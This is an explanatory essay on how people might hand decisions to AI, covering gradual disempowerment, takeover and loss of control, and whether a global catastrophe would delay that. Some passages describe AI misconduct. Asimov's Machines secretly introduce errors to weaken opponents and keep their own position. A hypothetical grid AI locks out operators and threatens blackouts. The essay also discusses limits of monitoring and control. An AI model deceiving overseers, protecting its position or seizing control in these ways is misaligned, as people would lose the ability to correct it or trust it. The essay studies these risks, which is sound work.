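# Handing human decisions to AI, and whether a global catastrophe would lower that risk

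## What it means for AI to be in charge, and what a catastrophe could change

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as writing text or forecasting demand. They already drive cars and trade shares, and some operate military drones. Researchers who study the long-run risks of AI ask whether people might at some point no longer run their own society. Much of their work concerns machines that seize power, but people could also hand over control gradually, giving up one decision after another because machines made those decisions better.

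One argument for expecting this is that economies, supply chains and technical networks may grow so complex that only AI can manage them, which would put AI in charge. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) briefly mentions in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that AI systems, used in ever more places, might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand it or shape what happens.

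Advanced AI needs chip factories, data centres, a great deal of electricity and people with rare skills. The counter-argument is that a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could destroy enough of these to postpone the transfer of control to AI, and perhaps to prevent it altogether. But a delay may only leave the same choice to a later generation.

### From advice to effective control

A city's power grid shows what "in charge" can mean. Supply must match demand every second, so operators in a control room start and stop generators, shift load between lines and, when nothing else works, cut off whole districts.

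At the advising stage, an AI system forecasts the evening's demand and recommends starting a gas plant at five o'clock. The operator weighs the recommendation against what she knows, such as a football match or a line under repair, and decides herself. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes tools that give operators such recommendations in real time.

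Under human review, the AI system makes the decision and a person checks it. With a *human in the loop*, people review and approve actions before the system carries them out (as defined in Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). With a *human on the loop*, the system runs by itself while a supervisor watches. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which deals with AI in critical infrastructure, that supervisor can interrupt the system, override it or take back control. If the grid operator has fallen asleep, a system that needs approval leaves the gas plant off, while one that is only supervised starts it.

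Deciding alone means that no person takes part in the individual decision. For example, if a power line fails overnight, the system reroutes power around it and the operators read about it later in the log. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* still expects people to set safety limits in advance and to have a fallback if something goes wrong. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) also keeps a role for the operator under what it calls full AI-based control, in which the AI handles simple functions without help and the operator decides how to combine them. Older equipment already acts alone to a limited extent. A protective relay disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second without human approval, and *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes the grid as the sector most comfortable with automation under strict limits.

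None of these stages determines who has *effective control*, which is the practical power to set aims, overrule decisions and change who or what makes them, regardless of who has legal authority. At the utility, this power belongs to the people who can choose to supply hospitals before offices, order the system to reconnect a district, and replace it with a competitor's product or human operators. The relay trips without human approval but has no effective control, because engineers chose its threshold and can remove it. An AI system that only advises may have considerable effective control if the operators have followed its recommendations for fifteen years, can no longer tell bad ones from good ones, and could not keep the power on without it. The utility's managers would still be legally responsible.

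A more exact account comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they think it takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics;
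- subordinate parts whose goals fit the main one.

A city council that votes to protect hospitals in a power shortage has a goal, but it has no control over whether the hospitals keep power if nobody on its side can read the state of the network or work the switches. Chin and colleagues also argue that control comes in levels and always belongs to somebody in particular. Operators may lose control of the switching while the council keeps control of priorities and prices, and the utility's owners may gain control that the residents lose. Asking whether AI is in charge therefore means asking which decisions it controls and who controlled them before.

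### Handover, gradual disempowerment, takeover and loss of control

In a *handover*, people choose to transfer decisions to AI systems, one step at a time. Each move in the control room from advice towards automation is a handover, and the city can undo it as long as it keeps people who know how to run the grid. The term does not imply that anyone ends up worse off.

Many handovers could together lead to *gradual disempowerment*. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, define this as a loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without a coordinated seizure of power. They distinguish a relative form, in which people stay well off while their share of economic influence shrinks, from an absolute form, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. A country with one automated power grid is far from either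 form, but it would be much closer if AI also ran the firms that buy the power and the ministry that regulates both.

An *AI takeover* is the active seizure of power by AI systems. An AI system running the grid, for example, would lock the operators out and threaten a blackout to get what it was pursuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that older accounts of AI catastrophe typically involve sudden events like this, and contrasts them with gradual accounts. Handover and takeover are connected, however. Bales lists the claims on which the case for expecting a takeover rests, and one is that people will first voluntarily give AI systems substantial power.

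*Loss of control* is the least precisely defined of these terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collected definitions from across the field and found no common one, since some focus on control and others on oversight. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), links it to a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control fades.

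The definitions all describe a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter. This can happen suddenly, as in a takeover, or gradually. Chin and colleagues stress that it need not leave any machine in command. For example, if automated systems across a region respond to one another's errors until the whole network fails, the operators have lost control without anyone else gaining it.

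*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend, and the word also refers to research toward that goal. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. A takeover normally presupposes a failure of alignment, and many accounts of it also presuppose superintelligence. Gradual disempowerment could happen without either. Every system in the country described above could do just what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems would not be enough.

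### What people could lose

Bales shows that AI systems can gain power without people losing it, because "power" can mean two things. *Power over* others is the ability to make them do what they would not otherwise do. *Power to* get things done is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who makes a fortune by discovering a cure for cancer can do more with her life, and her patients can do more with theirs.

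Even power over others can be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their good. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern the power to get things done, since money and other resources help with almost any goal. It takes a further argument to show why the way those systems acquire or use that power would harm people.

Bales separates three forms that human disempowerment could take.

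*Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Systems that controlled armies and large parts of the economy could force people to work for them or forbid them from building rival machines. On one view, unused power is still domination, so a grid system that could black out a city at will, and that no one could restrain, would dominate the residents even if it never caused a blackout.

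*Incapacitation* means that people can no longer make decent lives for themselves by finding food, shelter and company. AI systems could cause this without giving anyone orders. If they took most of the available land and energy for their own purposes, people might be left in unheated homes.

*Disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales imagines people who keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which people have no say. A smaller-scale example would be a city with reliable, cheap electricity where no person has a say in what the electricity is for.

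Bales developed this analysis for takeover and deliberately set the complexity route aside, but either route could leave people in any of the three conditions. Disenfranchisement fits a handover most closely. People can give up their say over the future while their daily lives improve, which also makes this condition the hardest of the three to notice.

### How large a catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, including permanent disempowerment. By this definition, a handover to AI could itself be an existential catastrophe if it were irreversible and closed off the futures worth having, but not if people could revoke it.

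Philosophers disagree about exactly how to define an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The choice matters for disasters that people survive, because an event that made a good future much less likely without ruling it out might meet the second definition but not the first.

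A *catastrophic setback* returns civilisation to a technological level it had at least 100 years earlier. For a setback in 2026, that means the technology of 1926 or before. Large cities then had electric grids, which people ran from switchboards, but nobody had built an electronic computer. The definition sets no death toll, though it is hard to imagine such a loss of technology without an enormous number of deaths. Even the death of 99.9 per cent of humanity would leave about eight million people, fewer than live in London today, so even a setback that deadly would be far from extinction.

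Milder global catastrophes kill or impoverish people across the world and leave technology roughly where it was. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the people then alive, but technology was much more advanced in 1945 than in 1939. A future war that wrecked the most advanced chip factories and little else would also count as a milder catastrophe. It might delay AI developers by some years, but it would leave hospitals, universities and governments intact.

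### Which human capacity the catastrophe damages

A catastrophe's effect on the risk of losing control to AI would depend on more than its size. Human capacity here means three separate things.

The *capacity to build AI* consists of chip factories, data centres, electricity, money and skilled engineers. The *capacity to supervise AI* consists of people who can tell when a system has gone wrong and institutions with the authority to stop it. For the grid's control room, these are the operator who can still balance the load by hand and the regulator who can order the utility to let her.

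The third is *leverage*, which people have because others need their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without human labour. A utility has to bargain with a maintenance crew that can walk out, but it loses that reason to bargain once machines do the maintenance. People can therefore lose leverage even in a society that is excellent at building AI and fairly good at supervising it.

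A catastrophe could affect AI systems and human operators unequally. Suppose a war destroys the chip factories and data centres but spares the city and its engineers. The AI system in the control room stops working, the operators go back to the switches, and the utility needs them more than before. Suppose instead that a pandemic kills half the operators and leaves the data centres running. The city may then give the AI system decisions it would never have handed over in an ordinary year, because no one else is available to make them. The pandemic could kill far more people than the war and still make the handover happen sooner.

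A collapse deep enough to destroy all three capacities would postpone the danger. The risk would then depend on the order in which the capacities returned, and in particular on whether the survivors' descendants could build advanced AI before anyone could supervise it.

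## Why growing complexity could lead people to hand over decisions

### Origins of the argument

The idea that complexity will put machines in charge is older than modern AI. Isaac Asimov used it in "The Evitable Conflict", a science-fiction story in *I, Robot* (1950). In the story, four giant calculating Machines, one for each region of the Earth, plan the world economy in the mid-21st century, and unemployment and famine have disappeared. People follow the Machines' instructions without being forced because "it was the wisest course and men knew it".

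Then small faults appear. A steel company produces 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the manufacturer's research director to check the Machines and learns that no human can check them. Engineers had built one artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and gone through ten such steps. Byerley then gives a Machine the data on its own steel decision and asks what went wrong, and it answers that the matter admits of no explanation.

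At the end, Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the Machines made the errors on purpose. The errors slightly harm members of a movement that opposes the Machines, which protects the Machines' position and therefore, in their judgment, humanity. Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that people never controlled their own future, because economic and natural forces always determined it. People in the story chose to hand over decisions, but by the end the Machines are secretly making sure that nobody takes them back. The outcome is benign only because Asimov gives every robot a built-in law against harming people, which amounts to assuming that alignment has succeeded.

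Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, wrote a darker version in his manifesto, which two newspapers published under duress in 1995. He murdered three people and wounded many others with bombs over 17 years, and he wanted to bring down industrial society. He predicted that people would drift into dependence on machines, without voluntarily surrendering power or having machines seize it. As problems became more complex and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more decisions because the results were better. Eventually people would be unable to make the decisions that keep society running, and would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". If people did keep control, he thought, a tiny elite would run the large systems and would not need anyone else's work.

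Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine. He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which named Kaczynski as the author only on the next page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and one of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of his. But he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt that he had to confront it. Someone could accept every step of that reasoning without adopting Kaczynski's programme. They could instead have human operators keep practising their skills, or refuse to automate certain decisions.

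Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning limits on research into the most dangerous technologies, and he took hope from the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. This remedy suits the main danger in his essay, machines and organisms that copy themselves. It is less suited to a drift into dependence, which happens through thousands of useful purchases and is harder to ban than a weapon. Joy also asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about a future in which people merge with robots. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kaczynski argued that people would lose control by getting used to such changes.

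### The argument in six steps

Kaczynski did not number his steps, and he left one of them out. The full argument runs as follows:

1. The problems that a society has to solve grow more complex.
2. On these problems, machine decisions come to give better results than human decisions.
3. People delegate a decision when a machine gets better results.
4. Judging a decision takes competence close to that of making it, so people who can no longer make these decisions can no longer judge them.
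5. People come to depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would be ruinous.
6. Therefore the machines hold effective control.

Kaczynski left out premise 4. He inferred control by machines directly from people's inability to make the decisions, but many people control work that they could not do themselves. For example, the members of a hospital board decide whether the hospital offers heart surgery, though they cannot perform it.

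Effective control includes the powers to overrule decisions, change the decision-maker and set aims. If premise 4 is true, people could lose the power to overrule, because someone who cannot judge a decision can only guess when to reject it. If premise 5 is true, they could lose the power to change the decision-maker. The premises do not cover the power to set aims. People might keep telling the machines what to pursue, and they would lose this power only if they could no longer tell whether the machines were pursuing it.

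### Complexity, better results and delegation

Premise 1 is easy to accept as a description of society as a whole. Joy adds that changes to a system with many interacting parts spread in ways that are hard to predict. Doctors overused antibiotics, for example, and resistant bacteria emerged. But a complex society doesn't have to give each person complex decisions to make. Chin and colleagues note that engineers build large systems from modules with clear interfaces, so a designer can use a module without knowing everything inside it. People handled a great deal of complexity this way long before AI. The argument therefore needs a narrower premise, that some important decisions involve so many interacting parts at once that nobody can usefully divide the decision up. Balancing a continental power grid may be such a decision, though choosing a school's reading list is not.

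AI may also create the complexity that people then need it to manage. In Asimov's story, the Eastern Region feeds 1.7 billion people, and the main crop of its soil-free farms is yeast. With the Machine's help, the yeast industry has grown twenty-fold in a decade. It now grows over 2,000 strains, some of which can no longer live without particular vitamins or amino acids. Only the Machine can plan the supply of these nutrients, and nobody would have built such a complex industry without it.

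Chin and colleagues describe real cases that resemble this one. Anyone can now generate fake evidence cheaply, while courts have to spend a lot to check it. Software also leads people to expect work to be finished sooner, so others need software to keep up.

If AI causes much of the complexity that premise 1 describes, people could refuse some of it. When mass-produced papers overwhelmed its moderators, one archive of scientific preprints announced that it would consider computer science survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed them. People can apply that rule without AI. The archive could do this because it decides which papers to accept. A court cannot reject evidence wholesale, and a firm that slows down alone may lose out to its competitors. Once people's food supply depends on complexity that AI created, it is also no easier to manage than any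 other kind.

Premise 2 raises the question of what counts as a better result. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. Klarna slowed its hiring and let its workforce shrink. Chin and colleagues recount that the service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and that the company started to recruit people again. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2024, so the episode is weak evidence of what they will be able to do. But it shows that a company can delegate work to AI on the basis of the wrong measure, in this case speed on routine queries.

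The premise is also harder to establish for some decisions than for others. Chin and colleagues distinguish operational decisions, which are routine and quick to test, from strategic ones, which are long-term and hard to prove wrong even years later. Rerouting a lorry is an operational decision, while expanding a business into another country is a strategic one. Organisations make few strategic decisions, so AI systems have few examples to learn from. A very capable system might make up for this through reasoning, but its owners would still struggle to show that its strategic decisions were better than their own.

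As for premise 3, people do not always give a decision to whoever would make it most accurately. Countries let citizens elect governments, for example, but hardly anyone defends this by saying that voters are the best available judges of economic policy. People also sometimes hand over decisions without evidence of better results, because checking is tedious. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without scrutiny, and warns that long chains of delegation among AI agents could make human oversight even shallower.

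Something like this happened at Starbucks in South Korea in May 2026. Seven people took part in approving a promotion, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan, which an AI tool had reportedly produced, was added later without going back to them for approval. The promotion fell on the anniversary of a massacre, many people read the slogan as mockery of the country's democracy movement, and the chief executive lost his job. Premise 3 therefore oversimplifies how people behave, but careless delegation makes a drift into dependence more likely.

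### Judging a decision that one could not make

Premise 4 carries most of the weight, and a simple calculation shows when it matters. Suppose that an AI system and a doctor each decide whether a scan shows a tumour. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 80 per cent. Their errors are independent, which means that a scan that misleads the doctor is no more likely than any other to mislead the AI. In 1,000 scans:

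- both are right in 760 (0.95 × 0.80 × 1,000);
- the AI is right and the doctor wrong in 190;
- the doctor is right and the AI wrong in 40;
- both are wrong in 10.

The doctor and the AI disagree in 230 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 190 of those, or about 83 per cent. If the doctor always overrules the AI, accuracy falls to her own 80 per cent. If she always defers to it, accuracy stays at 95 per cent and her review adds nothing. If she could tell when to overrule it, accuracy would reach 99 per cent.

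Most reviewers would fall somewhere in between. Let *h* be the share of the 40 cases with a mistaken AI in which the doctor rightly overrules it, and *f* the share of the 190 cases with a mistaken doctor in which she wrongly does so. Overall accuracy is then

0.95 + 0.04*h* − 0.19*f*.

Review helps only if *h* is more than 4.75 times *f*. In other words, the doctor must be almost five times as likely to insist on her answer when it is right as when it is wrong. This requirement becomes much harder to meet as the AI improves and the doctor stays at 80 per cent:

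| AI accuracy | Share of cases in which they disagree | AI right when they disagree | Ratio of *h* to *f* above which review helps | Largest possible gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 2.25 | 8 points |
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 4.75 | 4 points |
| 99% | 20.6% | 96% | 24.75 | 0.8 points |

The example leaves out two things that could favour the doctor. She may know something the AI does not, such as that an operation left a scar, which gives her good reason to trust herself in that case. Accuracy also counts all errors as equally bad, but an unnecessary second scan does far less harm than a missed tumour, so a reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy may still save lives. However, the assumption that the doctor and the AI make errors independently is often too generous to the doctor. If the scans that fool the AI are mostly the ones that fool doctors too, she will catch fewer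 of its errors.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a division of labour that fits these figures. People would accept an AI system's advice by default, but only where it has proved reliable, and a human arbiter would step in when signals conflict or a case lies outside the system's domain. The arbiter would have to recognise unusual cases, which is easier than outperforming the AI on ordinary ones but still takes skill. The paper cites warnings that automation erodes skills and that experts may not notice the loss.

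A common objection to premise 4 is that people already govern experts whose work they cannot follow. Few patients could assess a surgeon's technique, but auditors can inspect her results, another surgeon can offer a second opinion, and the hospital can dismiss her. Chin and colleagues want organisations to treat AI in much the same way, and to be able to promote, demote or fire a system as they would an employee. An organisation would give a system more responsibility in small steps, watch for when it performs worse than whatever it replaced, and then reduce its responsibility.

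These methods rely on conditions that may not last. The people who audit surgeons understand surgery, so they have the competence that premise 4 requires, even if the patient lacks it. A second opinion is most useful when the experts make different mistakes. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 per cent of the business market for direct access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They warn that similar models, trained on overlapping data, have the same blind spots. The comparison with experts shows that most people don't need to be able to judge a decision as long as some independent person can, but it is much less reassuring if no human can.

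Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A dispatcher who could never find the best route through forty towns can still see that a new route is shorter than the old one. Other decisions can't be checked this way. If an AI system advises a government to close its nuclear power stations, the effects take decades to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the stations had stayed open. Premise 4 is false for many operational decisions and close to true for many strategic ones, which do more to determine a society's direction.

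This difference is a problem for the whole argument. In premise 3, people delegate because they can see that a machine gets better results, but in premise 4 they can't judge its decisions. Both can be true if the machine has a long record. A farmer may know that a weather service gets 95 forecasts in 100 right without knowing which five will be wrong. But such a record takes many similar decisions with prompt results, and in those conditions people can usually check the outcomes anyway. No comparable record exists for a rare decision such as whether to go to war. The argument applies to such decisions only if people extend the trust a system earned on routine matters to matters on which nobody has tested it. They may well do so, but that would be a mistake, not the sensible choice of a better decision-maker that Kaczynski described.

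AI could also help people check AI. Suppose the hospital adds a second AI system, also right 95 per cent of the time and with independent errors, and the doctor decides only when the two systems disagree. Both are right in 90.25 per cent of cases, and they disagree in 9.5 per cent. When they disagree, each system is right half the time, so the doctor, who is right 80 per cent of the time, raises overall accuracy to 97.85 per cent. She can help despite being far less accurate than either system overall, because their disagreements identify the cases she should check.

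The gain shrinks if the two systems share most of their errors, because they will then agree on wrong answers that the doctor never sees. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes another problem, the "control paradox", in which tools for monitoring and explaining AI add complexity and may themselves become black boxes, with inner workings that people cannot follow. Regulators then find it even harder to judge whether their control is effective.

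But a check can be much simpler than the system it restrains. A device can stop a grid controller from cutting power to a hospital without analyzing why the controller tried to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures as ways to keep effective control without approving every action by hand. It says their value depends on whether they still allow people to constrain the system when conditions change. Somebody also has to decide which outcomes AI systems verify and which ones people examine themselves, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats as an important question in its own right. If people left that decision to AI too, they would have no independent way to tell whether the checks worked.

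### Dependence and the off switch

The officials in Asimov's story disagree about premise 5. Ching Hso-lin, who administers the Eastern Region, calls his job largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. Lincoln Ngoma, who administers the Tropics, calls the Machine a labour-saving device and says his people could manage without it, though perhaps less well and more slowly. Both regions follow their Machines. Ngoma's could stop because it has fertile land to spare, but Ching's could not because only the Machine can plan the food its people eat.

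Whether switching off would be ruinous therefore depends on whether people can still do the work themselves. Klarna could reverse course because people still knew how to do customer service. A company that waited thirty years might find nobody with the experience. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that institutions may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

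Even so, people can depend on others without being ruled by them. People in cities depend completely on farmers, but farmers do not govern cities, because no single farmer is indispensable and farmers seldom act together. If many different AI systems ran an economy and people could replace any of them, dependence on AI in general would not give any one system control. Premise 5 leads to the conclusion only if replacing the systems one at a time would also be ruinous, or if the systems acted together. If people could not replace them, it might be more accurate to say that nobody was in control, since separate systems might not share an aim.

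### Controlling outcomes instead of the AI

Chin and colleagues accept that people may be unable to control advanced AI directly, but argue that they might still keep control of what they care about. This is possible under their definition of control, which concerns people's goals and does not require command over anything else. In their example, a delivery company sets a driver's route and schedule, offers a bonus for meeting delivery targets, and sends a replacement if he cannot continue, but does not decide how he handles the lorry or lifts out each parcel. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog moves a whole flock without directing each sheep. Giving up control of details can even help, because an employer who gives skilled staff rigid instructions may prevent them from finding the solution he hired them to find.

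For AI, this means people should check whether food reaches the shops and patients recover, even if they could not reproduce the decisions along the way. Chin and colleagues would let organisations use AI to set lower-level goals, with proper checks, but only to provide analysis and advice where high-level goals are at stake. They also want society to encourage competition among AI providers and place heavier duties on a company as more comes to depend on it, as regulators already do with the world's largest banks.

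This partly answers premise 4, because people then need to judge only the outcomes, which is often much easier than judging the decisions. A city council that cannot follow any of the power grid's switching decisions can still count the hours its hospitals went without electricity. It can also keep setting the aims, since none of the six steps takes away that power. But a narrower version of the premise still holds. People lose control if they can judge neither the decisions nor the outcomes, or if they learn of bad outcomes too late to act.

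Chin and colleagues' own theory explains why judging outcomes takes some understanding of the AI. They draw on a theorem from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) that a good decision-maker needs a good model of what it is trying to influence. The delivery company has such a model because its managers know roughly how drivers respond to bonuses and deadlines. A government that delegated its economic policy to AI would need to know how the AI responded to rules and incentives, and would need statistics from a source the AI did not control.

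In Asimov's story, Byerley has figures showing surplus steel and a late canal, but he can't tell from these outcomes alone who is in control. He concludes that members of the anti-Machine movement have been disobeying the Machines' instructions. Only Calvin, who understands robots better than anyone else alive, sees that the Machines planned the errors.

Chin and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to their approach. Much of the debate about losing control concerns hypothetical AI systems that could completely undermine human oversight. They concede that people facing such a system could not achieve their goals, however much control they had over human institutions.

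## How competition could remove people from economy, state and culture

People can also lose control of decisions that they understand. Suppose AI systems assess claims for two rival insurers, and clerks at both companies check the results. The claims are simple, and the clerks catch a few mistakes. The checks cost €30 a year per policy, and each company makes a yearly profit of €20 per policy. If one company drops the checks and cuts its price by €25, it gains customers and its profit per policy rises to €25. The other must then drop its checks too or lose its business, even if both managers wanted to keep the clerks.

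In the complexity argument, people hand over decisions because they can no longer judge them. The insurers can judge these decisions but can't afford to keep doing so. Better explanations of how the AI reached its conclusions would not help them, but a law requiring both companies to employ clerks would. Aviation authorities, for example, require two pilots on large passenger aircraft, so no airline can undercut its rivals by flying with one.

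Kulveit and colleagues base their case for gradual disempowerment on this kind of competition. They published it in January 2025, and a version called *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) later appeared as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that people steer economies, states and cultures deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, but also have leverage because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. In their view, AI would remove that leverage, and people's deliberate choices would then have less effect too, because governments and companies have less reason to respond to people they don't need.

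### The economy

Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of US economic output, according to Kulveit and colleagues. It gives people influence because firms have to offer terms that workers will accept and make things that workers want to buy. When an AI system does a job more cheaply, the firm no longer needs the worker, who also has less to spend.

Earlier machines took jobs too, but people moved to work that the machines could not do. The argument depends on AI eventually competing with people in nearly all work, including any new kinds that appear. If people remained essential in even a few important occupations, they would keep some leverage. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, complained in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that most economists assume people will remain essential. He said their models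 include machines that make workers more productive but not machines that replace them altogether.

An economy without wages could still have customers, because firms, governments and the owners of capital could keep buying from one another while most people bought very little. A mining company, for example, can sell ore to a robot manufacturer and buy robots from it.

Duvenaud expects this to feel pleasant at first, because AI would make most goods and services cheaper and better. Relative disempowerment could become absolute later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or electricity runs short. Suppose a family has an income of €50,000 and pays €10,000 a year for the land under its home. Its income grows by 2 per cent a year, but AI-run firms also want the land, and their offers raise the rent by 10 per cent a year. After 22 years the rent is higher than the family's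 whole income, even though that income has grown by more than half.

### The state

An imaginary country of 10 million people taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. Over two decades, AI-run firms triple its output and take over most of the work. All the figures in this example are invented except the share of output that goes to wages at the start, which is the American share.

| € billion a year | Before | After |
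|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 57 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 61.5 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |

The government is now much richer, and nobody needs to be poor. Take-home pay has fallen from €42 billion to €10.5 billion, but the government could make up the whole loss with payments of €31.5 billion. That would leave €30 billion for everything else, compared with €26 billion before.

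The government has less reason to make those payments in the later period. In the earlier period, a general strike would have cut off almost all its revenue, because firms could not make profits without workers. In the later period, a strike would cost it €4.5 billion, perhaps a little more. If five AI-run firms earn €200 billion of the profits, their departure would cost it €40 billion, or 65 per cent of its revenue. They could threaten to leave to bargain for a lower tax rate. If the rate fell from 20 to 10 per cent, total revenue would be €33 billion, and full compensation for lost wages would leave only €1.5 billion for hospitals, courts and everything else.

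The government's investment incentives also change. Before, a school reform that raised wages by 1 per cent brought in €180 million a year in tax, while a policy that raised profits by 1 per cent brought in €80 million. Afterwards, the same percentage rise in wages brings in €45 million, and the same rise in profits brings in €570 million. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would therefore switch from investing in schools to investing in data centres.

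The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of the argument but doubts that taxation matters this much. Many people already pay no income tax, and this does not lead governments to ignore them. He thinks it matters more that the system needs people's work and that people can rebel if it treats them badly enough. The example cannot settle this, because it shows only what a treasury would gain or lose, and voters could still dismiss a government that looked only at revenue.

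States also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) applies the argument to armed forces. Commanders in an arms race will want systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper than people, and a country that declines to use them may look irresponsible. Replacing people with these systems would remove the kind of check that Stanislav Petrov provided in September 1983. Soviet satellites reported five American nuclear missiles approaching, and procedure required Petrov, the officer on duty, to alert his superiors. He declared a false alarm instead, and he was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

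Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might want its enemies to keep people in command, because a fully autonomous arsenal frightens everyone. Rival states would then share an interest in a rule like the one on airline pilots, although compliance would be much harder to verify.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to stories, beliefs, art and customs. People make these and pass them on, so an idea that harms the people who hold it may die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, numbered several thousand in the 19th century, and only a handful remain today.

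AI systems can already write songs and news reports and keep people company. If they also chose which songs and reports to pass on, an idea could spread without people, and its spread would no longer depend on people being alive and well. Duvenaud expects communication between machines to shape more and more of culture. He imagines that people living comfortably on an acre of land could come to seem "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of digital minds.

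This is the most speculative part of the argument. People have spread plenty of ideas that harmed them, such as wartime propaganda and cigarette advertising, so the fact that ideas needed people to spread them has never protected people much. There is also a strong commercial reason to keep pleasing human audiences, since advertisers pay for people's attention because people have money to spend. That reason would weaken only as people's incomes fell.

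### How a loss in one system weakens the others

A country whose workers were losing influence could try to protect them by law. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. In the imaginary country, five firms could fund election campaigns and own the main news outlets. The government that would have to restrain these firms would also get most of its revenue from them.

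People without jobs would have more time to protest, and AI could help them to organise. Duvenaud thinks this would make matters worse. He argues that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population could block roads all day, a state would have to restrict protest or collapse. The state would also lose less by restricting protest, since it would no longer need people to travel freely to work. Citizens who all lived on payments from a fixed budget would have less reason to defend one another's freedoms, because whatever one group won by campaigning would come out of another's share.

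But the links between economy, state and culture can also work in people's favour. Voters who still have real influence can tax AI-run firms and use the money to support households and independent journalism, which helps voters keep their influence. Because the links strengthen whichever trend is already under way, it matters a great deal how early people act.

### Whether states have treated people well because they needed them

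Duvenaud summarises his view of history as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that liberal democracy spread at about the time of the Industrial Revolution because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. He does not think it came from moral progress.

Some history supports him. Kulveit and his co-authors cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects because they needed money and men for their wars. South Korea and Taiwan industrialised under authoritarian governments, came to depend on educated workers, and became democracies from the late 1980s onwards. Rentier states, the closest existing parallel to the imaginary country, live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens, and often give those citizens little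 say.

But needing people has not always led those in power to treat them well. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved people and treated them atrociously. Stalin's government needed workers and soldiers, yet it starved millions of people and imprisoned millions more. Kulveit and colleagues, like Mowshowitz, accept that states have done terrible things to people they needed.

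There are also exceptions in the other direction. India gave every adult the vote around 1950, when most of its people were poor farmers who could not read. Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, who mostly neither work nor fight. Norway became wealthy from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found it.

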